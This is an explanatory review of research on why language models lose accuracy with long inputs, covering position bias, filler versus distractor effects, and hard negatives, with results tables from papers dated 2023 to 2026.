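Neither 2026 experiment includes GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. GPT-6 Astra scores high on the eight-needle MRCR test, so any blind spot it has in the middle can only be small, at least for retrieval. Zhang and colleagues checked the companies' main results tables for the four newer models in their experiment and found no scores from any of seven well-known families of long-input tests.

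### How the architecture favours both ends

One proposed cause is the causal mask, which lets a token use earlier tokens but not later ones. This gives more weight to the start of the input. Suppose the input has three tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. After one layer, the last token's vector is an equal mix of all three. In the second layer, the last token averages the three vectors again, but the first token is now part of all three, the second is part of two, and the third is part of only one, so their shares in the last token's vector become 61, 28 and 11 percent.

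Transformers also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that part of each token's vector passes through unchanged. This favours the end of the input, because the model predicts the next word from the last token. If half of each vector in the example passes through unchanged, the shares become 32, 24 and 44 percent. The middle token now has the smallest share, which makes the curve U-shaped.

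Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the general case for an untrained network, in which attention is nearly even. Without residual connections, the influence of a token on the last position after H layers is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

where x is the token's place in a long input, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With one layer, every place has an influence of 1. With two layers, the influence is 4.6 at one percent of the way in, 0.7 halfway through and 0 at the end. Residual connections then add a spike at the last token.

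Chowdhury tested this theory on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model by measuring how strongly a change in each input token affects the final state. The rank correlation between predicted and measured influence was 0.99. The trained version kept the broad U-shape but also had sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents.

A rival explanation is that the U-shape comes from position encodings, which supply the information about word order that the attention formula lacks. ALiBi, for example, lowers each match score by an amount that grows with the distance between the two tokens. RoPE, a more common method, rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, and many researchers think this makes distant tokens count for less. Chowdhury removed RoPE from the untrained model and got nearly the same curve, so RoPE is not needed to produce a U-shape, though it may still change the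 curve in a trained model.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine the three causes in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. Under fairly mild assumptions, they prove that the causal mask shifts influence towards the start, while residual connections and any encoding that favours recent tokens shift it towards the end. They compared their predictions with the measured influence of tokens across 30 combinations of trained model and dataset. The average mismatch was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for an earlier theory that left out residual connections and predicted that the first token would end up with all the influence.

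Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, provide evidence that these preferences don't depend on the text. They measured how much each position contributes to predicting the next word in four trained models. The pattern was nearly identical for ordinary and scrambled text. The preference for recent words grew from layer to layer, while the slight preference for early words faded. However, most of their inputs were only ten words long, and the last few words usually matter most for predicting the next one.

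These theories explain influence rather than accuracy. An untrained model has a U-shaped influence curve but can't answer any questions. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) shows that neither the causal mask nor residual connections force a U-shape on their own. The architecture also can't determine the size of the accuracy gap, because the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models that Li and colleagues tested still have causal masks and residual connections.

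Liu and colleagues had already found a case that the causal mask can't fully explain. Flan-UL2 processes its input with an encoder, which lets every token use both earlier and later tokens. When inputs were no longer than those in its training, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points between positions, as one would expect without a mask. With longer inputs, its accuracy followed a U-shaped curve too.

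### What training adds

In a paper that shares the 2023 paper's main title, *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue that the curve arises because some training text requires a model to recall information from anywhere in the input, while other text mainly requires it to recall the last few words. To test this, they trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns.

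In the first task, the models had to repeat the whole list in any order. They did so almost perfectly and tended to begin with the first items. In the second, they had to repeat only the end of the list, between one and seven items, and they recalled later items better. After training on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models had a U-shaped accuracy curve on the full list. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it now began its answers with items from either end.

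The same GPT-2 design thus produced different curves depending on its training, but architecture also matters. Salvatore and colleagues gave the full-list task to two other kinds of network. One that reads strictly from left to right also began with the first items, while T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, was about equally likely to begin anywhere in the list.

They also tested whether the heavy attention on the first token helps produce the preference for the start. They disrupted the layers in which some heads gave that token more than 80 percent of their attention. Recall of the full list got worse, most for the first item, and the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their U-shaped curve. Recall of the last few items hardly changed. This is good evidence that attention on the first token supports the preference for the start, although disrupting whole layers is an imprecise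 method.

The experiments can't show that ordinary training text contains this mix of demands, or that the mix produces the curve in large models. The largest model tested had about a billion parameters and showed the weakest effect.

### Testing the attention explanation

If uneven attention causes the errors, correcting it should remove them. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, tried this on models with seven billion parameters. (The first author is Cheng-Yu Hsieh, not the Cheng-Ping Hsieh who led the work on RULER.)

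They first measured how much attention the model Vicuna gave to each of 20 passages. Passages near the start and end received the most, even after Hsieh and colleagues had shuffled them. When the model answered wrongly, its answer usually resembled a passage that had received a lot of attention. This is only a correlation, so they went on to change the attention itself. They assumed that the attention on a passage d in position k is roughly a sum of two parts:

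Attention(d, k) = relevance(d) + bias(k)

To find the bias, they put the same meaningless passage in each position and measured its attention there. Subtracting that from the attention on a real passage in the same position cancels the bias:

Attention(d, k) − Attention(dummy, k) = relevance(d) − relevance(dummy)

The last term is the same for every passage, so the result ranks the passages by relevance alone. In a test with the right passage in the middle, that passage was among the three with the most attention in only 20.5 percent of cases, not much better than the 15 percent expected by chance. After the subtraction, the figure was 68.3 percent. The model's attention therefore often reflected which passage was relevant, but its bias toward certain positions hid this. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) similarly found, using a different method, that models often encode where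 the target information is but still fail to use it in their answers.

Hsieh and colleagues then rescaled the attention to match these corrected values while the model wrote its answer. When the right passage was in the middle, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points across two models and two sets of questions. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because they changed the attention and the answers improved.

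The gain from rescaling doesn't prove that position bias was the whole problem. Accuracy improved in 22 of 24 cases, including cases in which the right passage was already in a favoured position, where removing a bias towards the ends shouldn't help much. The rescaling also gives more attention to relevant passages in general, which probably accounts for part of the gain. Hsieh and colleagues say that they have not found the root cause of the bias.

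### Why position matters little in search results

Most of these experiments put one right passage among distractors and move only that passage. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) also moved the distractors. They scored each distractor by the probability that a model would try to answer from it instead of saying that it contained no answer. They called distractors hard if they scored above 80 percent and weak if they scored below 20 percent.

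With one right passage and four weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B showed a shallow version of the familiar U-shaped curve. It scored 80.8 percent with the right passage first, 79.0 percent with it second and 82.7 percent with it last. Hard distractors followed the same pattern, misleading the model in 36 to 44 percent of cases when they were at the start or end of the list and in 28 to 34 percent when they were in the middle. A passage at the start or end therefore has more influence on the answer, whether the passage is right or wrong.

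In real search results, the two effects largely cancel out, because the top results include both the right passages and the most misleading ones. With the better search systems in the experiment, more than 60 percent of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten results. Putting the top results in the best positions therefore increases the influence of both the right passages and the misleading ones.

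Cuconasu and colleagues compared five ways of ordering the top five passages, including two based on the measured preferences of each model. None was significantly better than a random order for any of the four models they tested. For Llama 3.3 70B, all five orderings scored between 74.3 and 75.5 percent.

The test covers only short factual questions and lists of five or ten passages, so it doesn't show that position is harmless in a 300-page contract. Nobody has sorted the clauses in such a contract by relevance, and a misleading clause is no more likely than any other to be in a favoured position.

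## Is the harm done by length or by content?

Length and content can each reduce a model's accuracy, but how much depends on the task. When a model only has to find a fact, thousands of tokens of neutral text often don't reduce its accuracy, and most of the loss comes from text that could be mistaken for the fact. When it has to calculate or reason, irrelevant filler can also reduce accuracy, though usually less in the leading models than in small ones.

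Most tests of long inputs can't separate the effects of length and content. Adding distractors to an input also makes it longer, so a lower score could be due to either change. Shortening an input may remove evidence along with the distractors, and then the model does worse for a reason unrelated to length.

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) made an early attempt to isolate the effect of length in *Same Task, More Tokens*. They asked five models true-or-false questions that required two facts, such as whether Samantha is younger than Julian, given that Samantha is younger than Julie and Julie is younger than Julian. When they padded the text with irrelevant paragraphs, from about 250 tokens to 3,000, average accuracy fell from 92 to 68 percent. In another version, the padding consisted only of copies of the two relevant paragraphs. Accuracy still fell, although the models didn't have to find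 the relevant facts among irrelevant text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy with the copies than with irrelevant text. But text that repeats two paragraphs many times is unusual input, and later experiments tried filler with less content.

### Blank and masked filler

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. They used four tasks: adding three of 50 listed numbers, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming problems (HumanEval).

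In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word, to check whether it could still find the evidence. With Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without filler. Its accuracy on the exam questions still fell by 24 points, so it often failed to use text that it could find.

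Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces, because essays can distract a model. Llama still lost 48 points on the sums, and Mistral 7B lost 30 points on school maths. Even when all the spaces came before the evidence, with the question straight after it, the models lost up to 20 and 17 points.

Finally, they masked the filler. Masking leaves tokens out of the attention calculation, so the softmax sum covers the same tokens as in the short version and the filler can't dilute the attention on the evidence. The masked tokens still take up positions, so the question remains 30,000 places after the evidence. Masking requires access to the network, so they tested the commercial models only on the version with spaces. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

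| Model | Filler | Sums | School maths | Exam questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Masked | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Masked | −34.0 | −15.1 | −11.8 | −7.9 |
| GPT-4o | Spaces | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Spaces | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |
| Claude | Spaces | −4.8 | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 |

The commercial models lost far less, except that Claude's score on the exam questions fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so Claude was probably often declining to answer or answering in the wrong format. Its scores for sums and programming match each other at every length, which looks like a copying error, so at least one set is unreliable.

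As a remedy, Du and colleagues propose having the model first recite the relevant evidence, then answer the question from a new, short prompt that contains only what it recited. With about 26,000 tokens of filler essays, this raised Mistral's score on school maths from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. It also raised the score from 70.6 to 76.2 percent without filler, so part of the gain is unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained up to four points on one of RULER's question-answering tasks. The remedy depends on accurate recitation, however, and the open models made so many retrieval errors on RULER that it lowered their scores.

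### A control for the masking test

Masking removes the content of the filler, but it also creates an input unlike anything in training, with a gap of thousands of positions and nothing in it. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether this gap causes the loss. (This is Yinuo Liu, not the Nelson Liu who led the 2023 experiment on position.)

Liu first repeated the masking test on exam questions with two other models and found similar losses, 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. Liu then tested plain retrieval. The input includes a statement that the secret code of the river is 4821, and the model has to complete a sentence with that code. The filler was either neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the same text masked, or more statements about secret codes.

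With 32,000 tokens of neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96 to 99 percent of the time. Masking the same text lowered that to 48 to 54 percent. The gap in positions explains the drop better than length does, because the visible filler was just as long and did much less damage.

The statements about other codes did the most harm, reducing accuracy to between 11 and 21 percent in inputs of 8,000 tokens or more. Nearly all of this loss came from statements that gave a different code for the river. In shorter inputs that happened to contain no such statement, accuracy stayed at 97 percent or higher in all five models. A second code for the river contradicts the evidence, so it is counterfactual context, in the terms used earlier, and not irrelevant context.

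Whitespace is also a poor control. On the exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent without filler and 57.5 percent with neutral text that brought the input to 4,096 tokens, but only 36.0 percent with whitespace. Long runs of spaces may themselves be harmful, perhaps because they are rare in training text. The whitespace and masking experiments therefore probably overstate how much ordinary length lowers accuracy.

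These results don't prove that length is harmless, though. Liu did not test neutral text on exam questions beyond 4,096 tokens, and the retrieval test used only models with three billion parameters or fewer. One of them, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91 percent with only 2,048 tokens of neutral filler.

Two other experiments also suggest that content matters more than length. Kukreja and colleagues varied the length of the irrelevant text before prompts like "The capital of Germany is" from one token to 300. The damage to the right answer's score stopped growing at about 50 tokens. In *MUDDLE* (2026), which matches distractor documents for length, random documents left gpt-5-mini close to its normal score.

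### Shorter reasoning after irrelevant text

The best recent evidence that unrelated text can harm abilities other than retrieval comes from reasoning models. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five of them on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, giving each problem once alone and once after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
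|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

All five models reasoned less and scored lower, although a loss as small as Gemini's could be chance. In a repeated test of two of the models on 30 of the problems, most of the loss was on medium and hard problems.

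The plays didn't seem to confuse the models. In the Qwen3-32B reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues read, the model briefly mentioned the passage, called it irrelevant and continued. It mainly did less checking. Its reasoning was 12 percent shorter than usual before the first candidate answer and 36 percent shorter after it.

To test whether the added text itself made the model stop reasoning sooner, the researchers took nearly complete reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning in 21 percent of cases with no Shakespeare before the problem, 26 percent with 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 46 percent with 16,000. The reasoning it continued from was identical, so the difference must come from the text before the problem. The increase suggests that length plays a part, but without a neutral filler for comparison, it's hard to say how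 much of the effect is due to the text being Shakespeare.

Shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 16 percent less when Shakespeare text preceded the question, but scored 89.6 percent with and without the text. The score of gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3 to 57.6 percent when the text was added.

### Chroma's report on context rot

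In July 2025, Hong, Troynikov and Huber published *Context Rot*, a report on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They work for Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly. They aimed to keep the task the same while the input grew.

Most of the experiments extend the needle test. Each of two haystacks, Paul Graham's essays and a collection of research papers, had one question and eight needles that answered it, some worded more like the question than others. As the input grew longer, accuracy fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question. With short inputs, the better models could answer correctly even from the least similar needles, so the wording alone wasn't too hard for them. The needle's position made no notable difference.

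The next experiment included distractors. The question was about the best writing advice the user had received from a college classmate, and the distractors described advice from a professor, the worst advice from a classmate, or advice the user no longer believed in. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to respond that no answer could be found, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

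Hong and colleagues also shuffled the haystack's sentences into a random order. All 18 models did better with the shuffled text than with the original essays and papers. The two versions had the same length and the same sentences, so length can't explain the difference. They don't know why it happens.

A more realistic test used 306 questions about long chat histories. Every model did better with only the relevant parts of the chat, about 300 tokens, than with the full history of about 113,000. Much of the gap for the Claude models came from their declining to answer. The full history included distractors as well as unrelated chat, so the comparison shows how much performance a user loses by including everything, but not whether length or content causes the loss.

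The simplest task was to copy a text that repeats one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word inserted. The models copied less accurately as the text grew, and some added random words or refused. The answer has to be as long as the input, so the task tests writing long text as much as reading it.

Hong and colleagues conclude from the needle experiments that input length is the main cause of the decline, because only the haystack changed. However, they deliberately wrote needles on topics that were common in the haystack. A longer selection of Graham's essays usually contains more passages about writing, so the number of near matches probably grew with the length. This explanation fits the finding that models picked out a needle about research papers from Graham's essays more easily than one about writing. In the haystack of papers, however, the needle's topic made little difference.

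### Cutting the input down

Removing text can separate the effects of length and content only if the experimenter knows which text the answer depends on. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) shortened the same inputs to a quarter of their length in two ways: a blind cut that removed the middle, and a selective cut that removed only filler and kept every sentence of the evidence. The main test was BABILong, with 240 questions about short stories hidden in up to 32,000 tokens of book text.

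| Model | Score with full input | Change after blind cut | Change after selective cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | −13.8 points | +8.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5–33.3% | −17.5 points | +10.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7–72.5% | −43.3 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1–93.3% | −61.3 points | +1.7 points |

The blind cut left the whole story intact in fewer than one percent of the inputs. The best model's performance fell the most because it had used the missing sentences most effectively. Someone who used only the blind cut would wrongly conclude that shorter inputs are themselves much worse, especially for the best model.

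The selective cut shows how much the filler itself hurt performance. Haiku and Sonnet improved significantly, while the changes for Opus and GPT-5.5 were within the range of chance. GPT-5.5 was already above 90 percent, so filler from novels was evidently a minor problem for it at these lengths. A perfect search system that removed most of the filler would improve its score very little on this test.

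The result for Opus is less reassuring than its average suggests. A quarter of the questions had no filler, so the selective cut removed nothing from them, and the typical input was only about 7,000 tokens long. On one of the three types of question, Opus scored 90 percent without filler but only 40 percent in inputs of 32,000 tokens. It scored 35 percent when those inputs were cut to a quarter of their length, and the remaining filler may still have been enough to lower the score. Each score comes from only 20 questions, but a gap of 50 points is too large to put down to chance.

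Arjmandi also ran the comparison on longer inputs, up to about 180,000 tokens. On GraphWalks, the selective cut made no significant difference to any of the four models. On MRCR, which was run only on the Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 lost 11 points even though the selective cut kept all the matching requests and replies. Arjmandi suggests that the deleted turns contained useful context.

All of these inputs are artificial and far shorter than a million tokens. Prose from old novels has little in common with the story sentences in BABILong, so the main test doesn't measure how strong models cope with hard negatives.

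Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) did include hard negatives in *The First Drop of Ink*, but they tested smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They started with about 131,000 tokens of Wikipedia passages, of which a fifth were hard negatives and the rest random. They then removed random passages while keeping every hard negative, and accuracy rose as the input shrank to 47,000 tokens.

In a second series, they began with four-fifths hard negatives and removed only those. The gains were nearly the same as in the first series until the inputs shrank to 47,000 tokens. Below that, the second series gained more as they removed the last hard negatives. Length therefore mattered in its own right for these two models, at least while many hard negatives remained. Part of the gain may have occurred because the original inputs filled Llama's entire advertised context window, and models often do badly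 near that limit.

### When a longer input means more work

Sometimes a long input is all relevant and just gives the model more to do. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models tasks such as counting the positive reviews in a list. They used only items that every model had classified correctly when given one at a time. The models still made more mistakes as the list grew, and at 2,000 items every model gave the right total in less than 20 percent of cases.

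To separate the effect of the number of items from that of length, Chen and colleagues added several sentences of meaningless filler to every item. This raised the average item from 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates barely changed. Across the unpadded lists, success had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the length in tokens. Among lists with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero. They did not run the padding test on the most expensive models or on very long inputs.

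The number of documents can also matter. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents in the input while keeping the total length and the position of the evidence constant. More documents made the questions harder.

*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between input length and score across 3,443 tasks that combine text and images, including maps, scientific figures and financial reports. The correlation was practically zero (−0.004) for Qwen3.6-27B and −0.12 for InternVL3.5-30B. However, InternVL3.5-30B scored zero on the financial reports because they exceeded its context window. Without those reports, the correlation was slightly positive for both models. The number of images had no consistent effect either.

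Wei and colleagues conclude that an input's length matters only when it exceeds the model's usable limit. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the long and short inputs came from different tasks, and a difference in difficulty could hide an effect of length. They also kept irrelevant material in the test to a minimum, so the low correlation can't show that models ignore distractors in images.

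## Which irrelevant material does the most harm?

Irrelevant material usually does the most harm when a model could use it in an answer, as with an extra number in a maths problem or a passage that suggests a different answer. Whether the material is on the same topic as the question matters less. In a 2026 test with real documents, adding four unneeded documents on the right topic lowered three recent models' scores by between one and six percentage points. The amount of material also matters, though the first misleading passages tend to do more harm than later ones.

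### One extra sentence in a school problem

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, a test made by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems, just before the question. In one problem, a bar of soap costs Maria $8 and lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months.

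Maria needs 12 ÷ 2 = 6 bars, so the answer is 6 × $8 = $48, which the model gave for the original problem. With the extra sentence, it calculated 12 × $8 = $96, as if she needed a new bar every month. When prompted to split the problem into smaller questions first, it wrote that Maria buys soap every 10 months and answered $960. Only the second wrong answer uses the 10 from the extra sentence, so a distractor can cause a mistake even if the model never uses its number.

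Shi and colleagues mainly tested code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. When it reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 95.0 to 72.4 percent. They also varied the added sentence in three ways:

| Property of the added sentence | Accuracy if it has the property | Accuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| On the same topic as the problem | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| Refers to a person in the problem | 68.3% | 76.6% |
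| Has a number of similar size to those in the problem | 70.2% | 74.6% |

Topic made the largest difference, but even an off-topic sentence, such as one about somebody's shoe size, lowered the model's score by 14 points.

The fall from 95 percent probably overstates the harm. Shi and colleagues chose only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and the model scored about 60 percent on a larger set of GSM8K problems. So it probably solved some of the chosen 100 by luck, and any change to their wording could have made it fail. This doesn't affect the comparison between on-topic and off-topic sentences, because the researchers added both kinds to the same problems.

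In the same experiment, the model solved only 6 of the 100 problems correctly with every added sentence. That sounds worse than it is, because each problem had about 40 versions and a single mistake counted as a failure. A model that got each version right 98 percent of the time, with independent errors, would pass on only about 45 percent of the problems.

### A clause that looks like a step

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a test called GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that seems to belong in the calculation but doesn't change the answer. ("No-op" is a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.) One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has after picking 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The added clause is "but five of them were a bit smaller than average".

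The five small kiwis still count, so the correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted them and answered 185.

The table compares scores on similar problems with and without such a clause. The last two models were OpenAI's first reasoning models.

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
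| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models tend to turn statements into mathematical operations. In another problem, someone buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question includes the irrelevant fact that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 percent and answered $261.90. The researchers also showed models the right method by giving them eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant fact. Some models did no better, while others that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a lot.

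Ambiguous wording may explain some of the errors. One question asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably take the condition as a request to leave out the donated items.

No scores on GSM-IC or GSM-NoOp appear to be public for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. One obstacle is that Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the GSM-NoOp problems, according to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026). Qu and Gomes had to write their own version. They traced the failures of Llama 3.3 70B to the stage where it selects which operations to perform, which fits the kiwi error.

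*Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes a third test, GSM-Plus, which inserts sentences that are on topic but useless for solving the problem. These sentences lowered the scores of the larger and more advanced models of 2024 as well.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from experiments with much longer distractors. Rodionov and colleagues used passages from Shakespeare, and Zhang and colleagues used inputs full of other maths problems. Both kinds of distractor could lower accuracy, but neither experiment shows how often a current model would subtract the small kiwis.

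### Similar documents and random documents

School problems are short and artificial. *MUDDLE* tests models on 270 questions about 85 real documents, such as research papers, financial reports and product manuals. The model receives the source document alone, with two or four hard negatives, or with two or four random documents.

The researchers found the hard negatives by searching for documents on the same topic as the source. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to screen out candidates that gave away the answer, then checked the rest by hand. Each random document was a hard negative for some other question, so the two groups had similar origins and lengths. The source document stayed in the same place for every model.

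| Input | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source document alone | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| With 2 hard negatives | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| With 2 random documents | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| With 4 hard negatives | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| With 4 random documents | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

gpt-5-mini answered 15 fewer questions correctly with four hard negatives than with the source alone, and four fewer with four random documents. The difference between hard negatives and random documents was statistically significant for this model when the researchers pooled the results for two and four documents.

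The other two models don't clearly show the same pattern. Gemini's scores hardly changed, and with four documents it did slightly better when they were hard negatives than when they were random. Grok lost about six points with four hard negatives, a significant drop, but it also lost almost four points with four random documents.

The inputs were only roughly matched in length. With two distractors, the typical input with hard negatives had 11 percent more characters than the typical input with random documents, and with four it had 6 percent more. The researchers ran each test only once, and they warn that they can't fully separate the effect of topic from the difference in length. They also tested distractors only as text, because page images of so many documents exceeded the companies' input limits.

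Sharing a topic may be a weak sign that a document will mislead. Suppose a question asks for a company's revenue in 2024. Another company's annual report is on the same topic but names a different company. An outdated draft of the right company's report is far more dangerous, because it gives a wrong figure for the right company and year. *MUDDLE* searched for hard negatives that shared a topic and didn't require them to contain a competing answer.

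Other experiments support this distinction. The second river code in Liu's 2026 retrieval test and the wrong pieces of writing advice in Hong and colleagues' experiment both competed with the right answer. The sentence about Russia's language did not compete with the right answer, and it helped. Topic matters even less when finding the right text isn't the main difficulty, as in GraphNIAH, where the kind of filler made no reliable difference.

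### How many misleading passages it takes

*MUDDLE* uses at most four hard negatives. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao and colleagues varied the share of hard negatives in the input from zero to 100 percent while keeping the total length fixed. They used short Wikipedia passages. In one series, the rest of the input was a few simple sentences, such as "The grass is green", repeated over and over.

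These scores are for questions that people typed into Google, with inputs of about 128,000 tokens. The last column shows how much of the total loss came with the first 10 percent of hard negatives.

| Model | 0% hard | 1% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 100% | Loss from the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 29.0% | 29.5% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 85.5% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 58% |
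| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 69.0% | 42.5% | 45.5% | 41.0% | 32.5% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 91.5% | 88.0% | 87.0% | 84.5% | 82.0% | 77.5% | 50% |

In these models, the first 10 percent of hard negatives caused at least half of the lost accuracy, compared with the 10 percent they would have caused if every hard negative did the same damage. Removing nine-tenths of the hard negatives from an input full of them would therefore recover at most half of that loss, and less in the smaller models.

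The name "first drop" is a little misleading, however, because even one percent of a 128,000-token input is about ten passages of 100 to 150 tokens each, and 10 percent is about 100 passages. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.5 points with the first ten passages, which could be chance, since each score comes from 200 questions.

The later part of the curve also falls. Llama 3.1 8B lost 13 points when the share rose from 1 to 10 percent and another 10.5 when it rose from 10 to 100, so each tenfold increase lowered its score by roughly the same amount. With 4,000-token inputs, where 10 percent is only about three passages, the same model lost nothing from the first 10 percent.

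Gao and colleagues explain the curve with the softmax formula. If p is the share of distractor text that consists of hard negatives, the attention on the right passage is approximately

attention(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Relative to the right passage, a is the total weight the distractors would receive if they were all filler, b is the weight they would receive if they were all hard negatives, and c is the weight of everything else, such as the instructions. Hard negatives receive more attention than filler, so b is larger than a, and the denominator grows by the same amount with each equal step in p. The result therefore falls steeply at first and more gently later. For example, going from 1/1 to 1/2 halves it, while going from 1/101 to 1/102 barely changes it.

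They then measured match scores in Llama 3.1 8B, using the small set of attention heads that do most to retrieve relevant text. The right passage scored 7 to 10 points above the filler but only 2 to 3 points above the hard negatives. On average, the hard negatives scored 5.83 points above the filler. Since e^5.83 is about 340, a token in a hard negative gets about 340 times the attention weight of a filler token. When hard negatives make up a tenth of the distractor text, they receive about 97 percent of the attention that goes to distractors.

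This explains the bend in the curve but not the size of the drop. With a ratio of 340, the formula implies that a one percent share of hard negatives removes more than three-quarters of the attention on the right passage, and a 10 percent share removes about 97 percent. Llama's accuracy fell by only 1.5 and 14.5 points, respectively. Evidently the model can often answer correctly with a small fraction of the original attention.

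Gao and colleagues also tried to sharpen the model's attention by dividing the match scores by 0.9, which should favour the passage with the highest score. Accuracy fell at every share of hard negatives. They suggest that the change disrupted a model trained without it, so the result neither supports nor refutes their explanation.

### Can random passages help?

A surprising exception is that carefully placed random documents can sometimes improve a model's answers, according to *MUDDLE*'s summary of Cuconasu and colleagues' 2024 paper, *The Power of Noise*.

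Liu and colleagues raised accuracy in 2023 by replacing hard negatives with random passages. This shows that random passages do less harm than hard negatives, but not that they help. To show that they help, an experimenter has to add them to an input and get better answers than without them.

More recent experiments show little sign of a general benefit. In *MUDDLE*, gpt-5-mini answered one more question correctly with two random documents than with the source alone, a difference well within chance, and the other two models did slightly worse. Niu and colleagues found that unrelated sentences and random tokens slightly lowered the score of the right answer in all their models except the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. A benefit is still possible with particular models or arrangements, since neither experiment repeats the 2024 design.

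Random passages can do serious harm in long inputs. Gao and colleagues ran a second series of tests in which random Wikipedia passages replaced the repeated sentences. The table compares inputs of about 128,000 tokens, each with only one kind of distractor. The Google questions usually need one fact, while HotpotQA, another question set, requires the model to combine several.

| Model | Google questions: repeated sentences | Random passages | Hard negatives | HotpotQA: repeated sentences | Random passages | Hard negatives |
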